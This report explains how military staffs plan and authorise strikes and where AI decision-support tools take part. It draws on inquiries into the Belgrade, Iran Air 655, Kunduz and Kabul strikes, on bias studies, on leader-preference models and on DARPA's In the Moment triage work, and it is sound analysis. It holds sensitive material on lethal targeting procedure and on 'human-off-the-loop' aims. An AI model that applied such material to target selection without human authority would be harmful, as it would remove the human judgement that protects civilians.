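# AI Decision Support and Human Staff in Military Command and Strike Authorisation

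## How a strike is planned and approved, and where AI takes part

Military command means deciding what armed forces will do and directing them while they do it. A commander's staff, the officers and analysts who gather information, draft plans and check targets, prepares most of what the commander decides. Senior officials above the commander are the ministers, top generals and advisers who counsel a political leader on using force or approve it on the leader's behalf. Armed forces now use AI decision-support systems for part of this work. These systems are software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a military decision that a person formally takes. Much of the argument about them concerns strike authorisation, which is an authorised person's formal decision that forces may attack a given target.

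Computers have helped staffs for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes older aids that follow fixed rules and always give the same answer for the same input, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and people often find it hard to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang also question the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, which they think it weakens in many instances. They keep the term because it is common.

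### Going to war, planning a campaign, approving a strike

People say "the decision to use force" about three different things, and it pays to ask which one they mean.

Political leaders, such as a president, prime minister or cabinet, decide whether to use force at all, with advice from senior officials. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls this decision the resort to force and distinguishes it from the conduct of a war already under way. Armies rehearse and refine their procedures for fighting, but a decision to start a war typically concerns a new enemy. It is also very hard to check afterwards whether the decision was right. If a leader orders a pre-emptive attack because software classified troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody is likely to find out whether the invasion was coming.

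In the American system, the joint force commander, who leads forces from several services in one operation, decides how to fight, within guidance from the president and the secretary of defense. The planning branch of the staff develops and compares several courses of action, each a complete plan for reaching a military aim, and recommends one. The commander's choice becomes a plan or order that sets objectives, priorities and restrictions for everyone below.

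Strike authorisation comes under that plan, and the rank of the person who can give it varies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that, during the campaign against Islamic State, the head of US Central Command at first had to decide how much risk was acceptable in any strike that might kill civilians. The coalition later let the task force commander or his deputy decide. For strikes on individual terrorism suspects outside the United States, the declassified rules in the Washington Examiner's *Drone strikes require ‘near certainty’ of target ID* required many proposals to go to the president and let the head of the proposing agency approve others. A person's rank therefore does not determine which kind of decision they are making. A president who approves an attack on one man is authorising a strike, even though the same president also decides whether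 to go to war.

### One planned strike

In an invented case, a fuel depot at the edge of a town supplies the enemy's air-defence batteries. American officers would handle this case using the procedure detailed in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), though the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) refers to later updates. Even close allies differ on basic terms such as "target". NATO defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a capability. The United States has formally reserved the right to follow its own narrower definition, under which a target performs some function for the adversary.

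Staffs often run the steps at the same time, so the order below is more logical than chronological. For air strikes, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the planning cycle at 72 hours, from the arrival of the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions.

Detection begins with the commander's objectives. Analysts ask which enemy systems stand in the way and which parts of those systems matter. For fuel, they estimate how long the batteries could run on reserves, how quickly the enemy could repair the depot and whether other depots could replace it. They request imagery and intercepted communications to find the site and describe it. The most familiar form of AI is used here, software that marks vehicles or storage tanks in pictures or finds patterns in movements and radio traffic. The analysts then pass the site to the next step with a location and a presumed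 function.

An analyst who thinks the depot is worth attacking then makes a target nomination. This is a proposal to attack a person, object or place, made before anyone has checked and approved it. The analyst opens an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, planning and legal material on the depot. Once the folder meets a set standard, the depot goes onto a list of candidate targets. (American officers also use "nominate" for a different, later step, when they put checked targets forward for a particular day's attacks.) Software can also produce nominations by scoring people or places against patterns in earlier records.

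The next step, vetting, is optional. Intelligence agencies review whether the depot matches its description in the target folder. The commander requests vetting where the risk of a mistake is high or where civilians may share the site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and take time from the riskiest cases. The agencies' findings do not bind the commander. A validation board or similar body then confirms that the target complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may fire. A depot that passes goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if a condition applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list.

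This stage is the main chance to catch a false positive, a person or object wrongly marked as a lawful target. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) brought to public notice the Pentagon's target development manual, which contains a warning in bold type that carelessness at this stage can do strategic harm to the United States and its allies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a fairly modest use of AI here. Staffs have kept their target data in spreadsheets and slides, copies at different headquarters become inconsistent, and an outdated copy can get civilians or friendly troops killed. One shared, current database would remove that kind of error, but it would not correct a target folder that was wrong from the start. If software multiplies nominations while the number of analysts stays the same, either the queue grows or each check becomes less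 thorough.

Specialists now work out which weapon, and how many, would put the depot out of action. For each option, trained and certified staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) governs these estimates and the no-strike list. Staff already use mathematical models of weapon effects to prepare them. AI can supply some of the inputs, such as a count of people near the depot taken from drone video, and any mistake in the count carries into the forecast.

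People disagree about how much weight to give the resulting casualty estimate. Under the 2018 manual, nobody may authorise a strike, or refer it upwards, on the estimate alone. Some American field commanders had earlier worked under a fixed ceiling on expected civilian casualties, called the non-combatant casualty value. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a value, or something like it, there is no "forcing mechanism" to make officers discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The Department of Defense replied that its estimation process is rigorous and that it keeps the method up to date. The disagreement bears on AI because a fixed ceiling is easy to program, unlike a commander's judgement.

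Throughout this process, the staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, reviews the choice of target and forces and advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. For the depot, the central question is proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The commander makes that judgement with the lawyer's advice. A language model could find the relevant rules or draft a summary for the lawyer, but it would rely on the same folder and estimate that everyone else uses.

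Authorisation starts with a draft list that combines the services' separate requests in order of priority. A coordination board reviews the list, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves, rejects or changes it. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the limits for the region, the case goes to the secretary of defense or the president. A routine target can therefore be authorised as one line on a list, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the air planning cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets at a time. An approved target may still not be attacked, since the list may hold more targets than there are aircraft. Tasking orders then tell the units what to do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see the best opportunities for AI at this stage, in matching aircraft, crews, weapons and tankers to targets, much as delivery companies route parcels, and in writing the long, rigidly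 formatted orders. The system they describe is hypothetical. It would plan strikes rather than authorise them, although a commander who receives a finished, workable schedule has less reason to reopen it.

The unit plans its mission from the folder. Before releasing a weapon, the attackers must confirm that the depot is where the folder places it, that striking it still serves the commander's aims and that they have positively identified it. The whole process is much quicker for an unplanned target, such as a missile launcher that appears on a road. The same legal requirements apply, but officers fit the work into the current day's operations, often with less detail on the target. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can sometimes carry out nearly every step itself, with much shorter coordination and approval.

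Damage assessment is the last step in the cycle. Analysts first confirm that the weapon hit and estimate the physical damage, then judge whether the depot still works and whether the batteries are running short. They also assess the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend a second attack if they think one is needed. AI tools already help to sort this material, and language models could speed up the reading of pilots' reports. Besides informing the next day's list, the assessments may be used to train later systems, which cannot learn from civilian deaths that nobody recorded.

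### Informing, recommending and acting

Müller and colleagues sort AI's contribution by whose work it does. Spotting vehicles in an image would otherwise fall to a junior worker, finding patterns in enemy movements to a trained analyst, and setting out likely scenarios and recommending courses of action to senior analysts. AI's role at each of these steps can also be classified by what reaches the person who decides. A system informs when it delivers a finding (these are storage tanks, probably in use), recommends when it delivers a choice (attack this depot first, with this weapon), and acts when it sets something in motion itself. The difference between informing and recommending can be small. A list of sites ranked by score contains no advice, but an officer with time for only ten of them will probably open the top ten.

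Systems differ in what a person must do before they act. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts or approves. The Maven Smart System, an American AI decision-support system that press reports connect with the 2026 operation against Iran, works this way when it sends target data and fire orders to artillery units, because a person must approve them first. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems from the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch that mode on. They did so with hand-written rules long before current machine learning, so the degree of human control is a separate matter from how sophisticated the software is. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after activation is an autonomous weapon and falls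 outside decision support.

In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, American commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, from AI that controls it. They say their own systems support it. This is an armed force's claim about itself, and the presence of a person in the loop does not prove it, because an officer who approves a strike may have read the folder for an hour or glanced at it for a few seconds.

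### What the software computes

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that engineers have tuned on large sets of labelled pictures. This produces a raw score for each label, such as fuel tank, water tank or truck. A standard formula, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns the raw scores $z$ into shares that add up to one, and the software reports the label with the largest share, or any label whose share exceeds a threshold. A language model typically ends with the same formula, but its labels are tens of thousands of word fragments. To write a recommended course of action, it gives every fragment a probability of coming next, selects one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the calculation many times.

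A score of 0.9 for "fuel tank" does not by itself mean a 90 per cent chance that a fuel tank is on the ground. The classifier can only divide its scores among the labels it has, so it may confidently label an object that fits none of them. Engineers can measure how often a score of 0.9 is right on pictures like those in the training set, but they would have to measure again for a new country or for snow. Raising the threshold usually gives fewer false positives but misses more real targets, and someone has to choose where to set it. A fluent plan from a language model shows no such score, but the same doubt applies because text can be probable, given the model's training, and still be wrong about the war.

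### Preferences or operational data

AI decision-support systems can be built on different kinds of material. Designers train or instruct a leader-preference system to make the choices a particular leader has said he or she would make, using speeches, written priorities or answers to questions about hypothetical crises. Such a system fits most naturally beside the senior officials who advise on going to war or on the shape of a campaign. It could copy the leader perfectly and still be wrong about the enemy. Other systems use operational data, such as sensor feeds, intelligence reports, target records and logs of past operations, and do part of the work of the analysts who find and nominate targets. These systems could be right about a general pattern but still misjudge a particular target, such as a depot.

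Either sort of system can be compared with the people whose work it shares in terms of information, errors, oversight and accountability. The first comparison is of the information available to each when the decision is due, including things nobody wrote down. The comparison of errors covers how often each goes wrong and whether somebody else would notice the mistakes. Oversight depends on how people treat the advice. With the same software, a staff can follow advice that is wrong (automation bias) or reject advice that is right (algorithm aversion). Accountability concerns who is responsible for the result. If the tanks at the edge of the town turn out to have held drinking water, responsibility could lie with the commander who approved a line on a list, the lawyer who advised on the folder, the analysts who accepted a classifier's label, or the company that trained the classifier on pictures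 from somewhere else.

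## What human staffs and officials know, and how they go wrong

A good staff officer knows things about the fuel depot that will never be in its target folder. She may have a friend she can call who once lived in the town. She may know that the informant who reported the fuel deliveries is paid per report, or that he has been right so far. A senior official who has worked with a president for years can often tell whether he means an order or is only angry. In September 1970, during a hijacking crisis, Richard Nixon told his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to bomb Palestinian positions in Jordan. Laird, by his own later account, thought this a bad idea. Relying on a sense of Nixon that no file contained, he blamed the weather and waited, and the order lapsed.

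Governments keep secrets in compartments, so a person who could spot a mistake in a plan may lack the clearance to see it. The CIA officers who planned the 1961 landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba kept the agency's own analysts out of the planning. Officers also get tired and receive more reports than they can read. Bad news tends to get milder as it passes up the chain of command, though this is hard to prove in any one case. In 2015 analysts at US Central Command complained that their superiors had edited assessments of the war against Islamic State to make it look more successful. A task force of House Republicans largely agreed, but in 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general did not substantiate the charge that anyone had falsified intelligence.

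Official inquiries into four mistaken attacks show in more detail what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. In each case, the US government was investigating its own attack.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, about 300 metres away. The CIA, which did not usually pick targets, had nominated the headquarters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), it was the only target the CIA picked in the whole campaign.

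In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director Tenet (1999) explained the error to a House committee. His officers had a street address for the intended target, but an air strike needs coordinates, and none of their three maps marked the building. One officer therefore estimated its position with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate location, and the position he arrived at was the embassy's. The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody asked how he had located the building. The agency forwarded the package without any caution about the location, so reviewers at European Command and the Joint Staff assumed that it was accurate.

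Two later checks should have caught the mistake but could not. Reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database, but the two matched because an analyst had already entered the location there. Tenet called this process circular. Other staff looked for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby and found none, because every database still listed the Chinese embassy at its pre-1996 address, four miles away.

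American officials had visited the new embassy several times, and some CIA employees knew where it was. Tenet's defence was that nobody was looking for the embassy. That is partly fair, but it also points to a weakness in relying on unwritten knowledge, because somebody has to think to ask for it.

An intelligence officer with no part in the targeting came closer to stopping the strike than any formal check did. He heard of the nomination by chance and remembered reading, years earlier, that the procurement agency was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to tell them. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. He returned on the afternoon of 7 May and discovered that the building was on that night's list. When he got through to Naples again, the aircraft was on its way. The officers there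 recalled him saying that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the same agency, and so remained a legitimate target. No senior manager ever heard of his doubts.

### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The error lay more with the crew than with the ship's data, unlike in Belgrade eleven years later, where the databases were wrong and some of the people were right. The captain decided to fire in self-defence, without a target folder or a lawyer's review, about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

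Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) compares the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off to impact, inside its assigned air corridor, and transmitting a type of transponder code that both civil and military aircraft use.

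The crew believed that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The identification supervisor had seen, once, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. According to Fogarty, the supervisor had selected the airliner on his device as it took off and then did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds. The device did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept receiving signals from the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and unusual atmospheric conditions that morning could have carried it to the ship.

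After that, people interpreted whatever they saw as signs of an attacker. A petty officer who kept the command team informed began calling out that the aircraft was descending, and was shouting it towards the end, even though the altitude on his own display was rising. Two Navy medical specialists attributed this to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious bending of the evidence to fit what one already expects. Fogarty also allowed that the man might have mixed up the figures for range and altitude.

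The captain's adviser on air defence could have settled the matter by looking at his console, but he passed the report on. He said of his shipmates, "I had no reason to doubt them." Knowing which sources to trust makes an experienced officer valuable, but here it misled him. Experience misled the captain too. The airliners he had watched kept to the centre line of their corridors, and this one was more than three nautical miles off it, though still inside a corridor twenty nautical miles wide.

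Some people did doubt the identification. An officer stood up and told the captain "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the warning had no effect. On a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, two crew members took the aircraft for a pilgrim flight and said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat and turned to other matters. No superior, ashore or afloat, could check the identification independently. The task force commander approved the engagement, but he had no usable live data link and knew only what the *Vincennes* reported to him.

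Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still closing and still not answering warnings. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system.

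That finding counts against the idea that putting people between the machine and the commander always makes a strike safer, but it doesn't prove the opposite. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, its large screens could not show altitude as it changed, and the identification device had helped to start the trouble. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, after the inquiry, the defense secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for the operators.

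### Kunduz, 2015, and Kabul, 2021

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, counted 42 dead. Afghan forces had asked for an attack on a different building a few hundred metres away, which they said the Taliban held. According to the inquiry that Central Command released in 2016, the gunship had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. A missile threat then forced it to fly farther out than planned. From there, the correct coordinates pointed its sensors at an empty field.

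The crew searched for a building that fitted the verbal description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved back, the sensors pointed at the right building, but the crew trusted the description. The American commander on the ground could see neither place. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there connected the coordinates with the list. Hospital staff reached an American officer by telephone about twelve minutes into the attack, and the gunship had stopped firing by the time headquarters understood the mistake.

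Comparing two sets of numbers would have been enough to catch the error in Kunduz, and software is good at that. The mistakes behind the strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 are harder to prevent. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. A drone crew and analysts followed one such car for about eight hours. They watched the driver visit places they thought suspicious and load water containers that they took for explosives. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

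Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no breach of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes), mistakes in execution and poor communication. A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily miss this in real time. The team in Kabul had many watchers and hours of footage, but nobody who started from the idea that this was an ordinary man running errands. Said recommended, among other things, that strike teams include people whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

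### Strangers in a war zone

In *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024), Danielson, Conway and Vonasch tested whether people who know nothing about a stranger in a war zone tend to assume the stranger is an enemy. They ran five studies with 2,204 members of the public. In the basic story, an American pilot in Iraq can destroy a farmhouse where an Islamic State chemical-weapons maker is hiding, but a second person is inside. Each participant read one version of who that person was and decided whether the pilot should fire.

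Among 464 Americans who took part in 2016, 77.9 per cent of those who read that the second person was an Islamic State soldier would bomb, compared with 24.2 per cent of those who read that he was an innocent farmer and 58.5 per cent of those told nothing about him. A repeat with 271 Americans in 2020 gave a similar pattern. In a further sample of 93, 61 per cent guessed that the stranger belonged to Islamic State. Those who would bomb put the chance that he did at 71 per cent on average, compared with 46 per cent among those who would not. It is unclear whether the belief or the decision came first, since people may also talk themselves into a stranger's guilt once they want to fire.

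Danielson and colleagues then varied the story:

- They gave 297 Americans an explicit probability that the stranger was an enemy. Willingness to fire rose with the probability and stood at 40 per cent when the odds were even. It was still about 30 per cent when the stranger was certainly a civilian.
- They moved the story to a war between two invented countries for half of 203 participants, to see whether Americans were simply siding with America. Ratings of how acceptable the bombing was hardly changed, though the yes-or-no answers were too noisy to establish that the two versions were equivalent.
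- With 579 participants they made the bystander an Iraqi or a Swedish reporter, either neutral or sympathetic to Islamic State. Nationality made no difference. Sympathy for the enemy did, and so did the participant's own agreement with statements such as "In war, everything and anything is fair game."
- They ran the original story with 297 people in Britain. Only 32.5 per cent would bomb the unidentified person, not significantly more than for the innocent farmer, and 37 per cent guessed that he was an enemy.

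The British result makes it hard to generalise about people as a whole. British participants rated the stranger as more deserving of death than the known civilians, so they had some suspicion, but it did not lead them to bomb. The samples also did not consist of serving officers. Danielson and colleagues found some sign that participants with military ties were readier to fire on the stranger, while research on police shootings suggests that training can reduce bias.

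The story also has no correct answer, because someone in a farmhouse with a weapons maker might well be an accomplice. However, varying how close the two people were made no difference in a supplementary study. The safest reading is that many Americans treat missing information as mild evidence of guilt. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions instead requires that a person be presumed a civilian when there is doubt.

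### Whether a group corrects its members

Staffs and cabinets decide in groups, where colleagues might cancel out each other's errors. Joshua Kertzer and three co-authors tested this in three large group experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They studied three tendencies that push people towards conflict: thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it, assuming that a harmful act was deliberate, and gambling to avoid a loss. Participants decided alone, in groups of equals or in groups with a leader.

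The groups were about as biased as the individuals, with or without a leader, whereas the popular account of "groupthink" would predict more bias in groups. Mixed groups did no better than groups of similar people and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. But these were experimental groups without a shared history or careers at stake, and the study tested for general biases, not for how groups use facts that only one member knows. An officer who knows where an embassy is can still help a group that is no less hawkish than he is.

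In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis gave the name groupthink to the way members of a close group suppress doubts to preserve agreement. His leading example was the Bay of Pigs. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, opposed the landing in private memoranda but said little in the decisive meetings, and later reproached himself for it. The president's brother had told him that the decision was made and that his duty was now to help. Schlesinger's silence looks as much like loyalty as like groupthink, and the two need different remedies. A better-run meeting would help somebody who hasn't noticed his own doubts, but Schlesinger was already aware of his.

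During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings so that they would argue more freely. Many of them had first favoured an air strike on the missile sites, but Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade. Janis contrasted this success with the failures he attributed to groupthink. However, he had picked famous cases whose outcomes he knew, and later laboratory work has only partly supported his theory.

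Dissent generally seems to have a better chance if it comes before the leader has publicly committed to a decision, and if the dissenter offers another course of action, as the supporters of a blockade did, and has enough standing to reach the leader. Even then, it can fail. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had access to President Johnson and argued at length against escalation in Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, but Johnson escalated after listening to him.

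The lower-ranking doubters in the four strikes were in a much weaker position to change the decision. The officer on the *Vincennes* said two words in the middle of a gun battle and proposed nothing. The intelligence officer in the Belgrade case had evidence but no role in the decision. The legal duty to refuse an unlawful order would not have helped either of them, because no order looked unlawful at the time.

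Dissent can also be wrong. In 1962 General Curtis LeMay, head of the US Air Force, told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich and pressed for an attack. When Laird held back Nixon's order without telling him, he may have prevented a blunder, but he also substituted his own judgement for an elected president's. People who value human advisers for restraining leaders are also accepting some risk of bad advice and secret disobedience.

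### How often people get it wrong

Nobody knows the overall rate of human targeting error, and it can't be estimated from four disasters that were investigated because they went wrong. The most useful figure would be the share of attacked targets that were not lawful targets, or $FP/(FP+TP)$, where $FP$ is the number of false positives attacked and $TP$ the number of lawful targets attacked. An armed force usually knows the total, but to split it into $FP$ and $TP$, somebody has to find out what was really in each building or car, often in territory the attacker doesn't control.

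Tenet told Congress that American and allied forces had struck many hundreds of targets in Yugoslavia with very few errors, but he could only have been counting errors that had come to light. The victims of the four strikes discussed here were hard to overlook. They were diplomats, airline passengers, the patients and staff of an international charity, and an aid worker's family in a capital full of journalists. If a missile kills a farmer in a remote valley because he was presumed to be a fighter, the records may list the strike as a success.

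First official accounts can be wrong. Crowe initially told the public that Iran Air 655 had been diving outside its normal corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty's inquiry contradicted him on all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the Kabul attack a "righteous strike". The Pentagon withdrew its account about two weeks later, after *The New York Times* traced Ahmadi's movements that day.

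The reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal came closer to measuring the rate of mistaken identity in 2017, when they published the results of visits to air strike sites in northern Iraq. In their sample of 103 strikes by the coalition against Islamic State, about one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. This still isn't a rate of mistaken identity, because some of those civilians died beside real targets, in attacks whose planners may have foreseen their deaths. The sample also came from three areas in one phase of one war.

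There is even less evidence about strikes that did not happen. When an analyst questions a target folder and the target comes off the list, the human check has worked, and armed forces rarely publish how often this happens. The inquiries describe in detail how staffs fail, but without that number it is not possible to say how many bad nominations they stop.

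## Systems built to follow a leader's stated preferences

When Melvin Laird held back Nixon's bombing order in 1970, he was guessing what the president really wanted. A leader-preference system similarly estimates what a leader wants from a record of what the leader has said, written or chosen.

### Three ways to build one

The easiest method is to give an existing language model written instructions. A designer places a description of the leader before every question. It might state that the leader will risk aircraft to destroy air defences early, but will refuse any strike likely to kill more than ten civilians. The description changes which word fragments the model is likely to produce, and therefore what it recommends. Staff can read the description, dispute it and change it in minutes.

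Ordinary language leaves gaps, though. "Will risk aircraft" gives no number, so the model fills the gap from its general training, which is unrelated to this leader. *DecisionFlow* (2025) includes such instructions for military medics. The one for a risk-averse medic is to minimise uncertainty and ensure adaptability, which can easily conflict.

Fine-tuning on past decisions changes the model itself. The designers pair each file the leader saw with the decision that followed. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make each recorded decision more probable given its file, by reducing the sum of $-\log p(\text{decision} \mid \text{file})$ over all the pairs. The model can pick up habits that the leader never put into words, but it can also pick up mistakes. The Belgrade target package looked sound to the people who reviewed it, so training on that case would teach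 a model to approve packages that look sound. A leader may also have made too few decisions to train on. A task force commander may approve hundreds of strikes, but a president decides whether to go to war only a few times, usually against a different opponent.

Paired choices need no history. The designer invents two options, asks the leader to pick one, repeats this many times and fits a formula that makes the answers as probable as possible. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, or utility, $u$, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

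$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(u_A - u_B))}$$

If options A and B have equal scores, the probability that the leader picks A is 0.5. It rises to about 0.88 if A scores two points more than B, and to about 0.99 if A scores five points more. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every option's score would not change these probabilities.

### A fitted rule and a firm limit

Suppose a leader answers several hundred questions about invented strikes, and the rule that fits best is $u = m - 0.8d$, where $m$ is military value in points and $d$ is expected civilian deaths. Each expected death then cancels 0.8 points of military value. Option A has a military value of 3 and no expected deaths. Option B has a value of 5 and two expected deaths. A scores 3 and B scores $5 - 1.6 = 3.4$, so

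$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(0.4)} \approx 0.40$$

The model predicts that the leader would choose B about six times in ten. A leader who answered more consistently might have the same exchange rate between lives and military value but a fitted rule of $u = 5m - 4d$. The gap between the options would then grow from 0.4 to 2, and $P(A)$ would fall to about 0.12. The fitted weights therefore reflect both the leader's exchange rate and the leader's consistency.

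Suppose that none of the questions involved more than five deaths, and the staff later enter a strike with a military value of 30 and 20 expected deaths. Under the first rule it scores 14, against 0 for doing nothing, and the model's estimated probability that the leader would approve is above 0.999999. But the leader may refuse any strike expected to cause more than ten deaths. Leaders with and without that limit could have given identical answers, because none of the questions came near ten deaths. Thousands more questions of the same kind would increase the model's confidence without making its prediction any more likely to be right.

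Asking the leader about larger strikes isn't enough, because a rule that gives each death the same fixed weight can't express a limit. The fitting program would compromise by raising the weight of every death, and the system would start refusing small strikes that the leader would approve. Somebody has to add a ceiling by hand, like the casualty value that some American field commanders once worked under. This covers only the limits that somebody thought to ask about. The same leader might refuse any strike near a shrine or during peace talks and never have had a reason to mention it.

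In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), three Air Force officers, propose that commanders themselves assign points to possible results. Machines would list the options and their possible results and estimate the probabilities, with occasional human help, while people would weigh the values. In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points to the destruction of an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to the loss of a fighter jet. She should change the points if she isn't indifferent between destroying one carrier without loss and destroying two at the cost of two fighters, since both total 1,000.

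This check is useful, but it also shows that a fixed value per carrier can't express some preferences. If the enemy has only two carriers, destroying the second may be worth far more than destroying the first. DeWees and colleagues expect that writing down a commander's values would help subordinates, and perhaps autonomous machines, act on them in her absence more faithfully than even the most carefully written rules of engagement would. They don't test this, and it seems doubtful where a firm limit matters, because rules of engagement can state one plainly.

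### In the Moment

Much of the published testing comes from In the Moment, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its first subject was triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, and it has not dealt with strikes. But its call for proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), set the aim of "human-off-the-loop" software, which would make such decisions without human approval or supervision.

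Developers usually test AI against known right answers, but in hard triage cases experienced people disagree about what the right answer is. Matt Turek, the manager of DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) programme, gave this as the reason for a new approach when DARPA (2022) announced the programme. DARPA asked for a measure of how closely software resembles trusted people. Researchers put forced choices to a small pool of these people, perhaps three to five, and use the answers to measure attributes such as tolerance of risk. The software answers the same questions, and an alignment score, notionally from 0 to 1, scores the match. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents this score as a way to establish appropriate trust.

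DARPA also did not want a fixed objective like those engineers build into self-driving cars. Its reason was that rules of engagement and a commander's intent vary between situations and can change within one, while traffic rules rarely change from day to day. One example in the call is a combat hospital run by a colonel who is also a trauma surgeon. Engineers would tune the software to that colonel, who would probably be responsible for its decisions.

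Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested whether written instructions could steer a language model's decisions. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (favouring patients who have behaved well). Twenty-one scenarios were about saving the most people, and only three were about sticking to protocol. The scientists labelled the answers to each scenario as high or low on its attribute. The model received an instruction to decide like someone high or low on that attribute, and scored a point for choosing an answer with the matching label.

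Without instructions, the best model, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, matched the high label 49 per cent of the time and the low label 51 per cent. With instructions, it matched 80 per cent of high targets and 76 per cent of low ones. Hu and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each question, five under the intended instruction and five under its opposite, and counted the opposite five as votes against. This raised the match to 83 per cent on high targets and 86 per cent on low ones. A smaller model, Falcon, hardly responded to the instructions.

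All these models are long out of date, and current ones would probably do better. But the score measures only whether a model followed an instruction in the way the scenario's writer intended. It isn't based on real medics' choices or the patients' likely survival.

An example in *ALIGN* (2025) shows what such an instruction does. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. Without an instruction, the software chooses to treat the thief first because of his injuries. Given the same medical facts and an instruction to weight moral desert highly, it chooses the other person and cites greater "moral merit".

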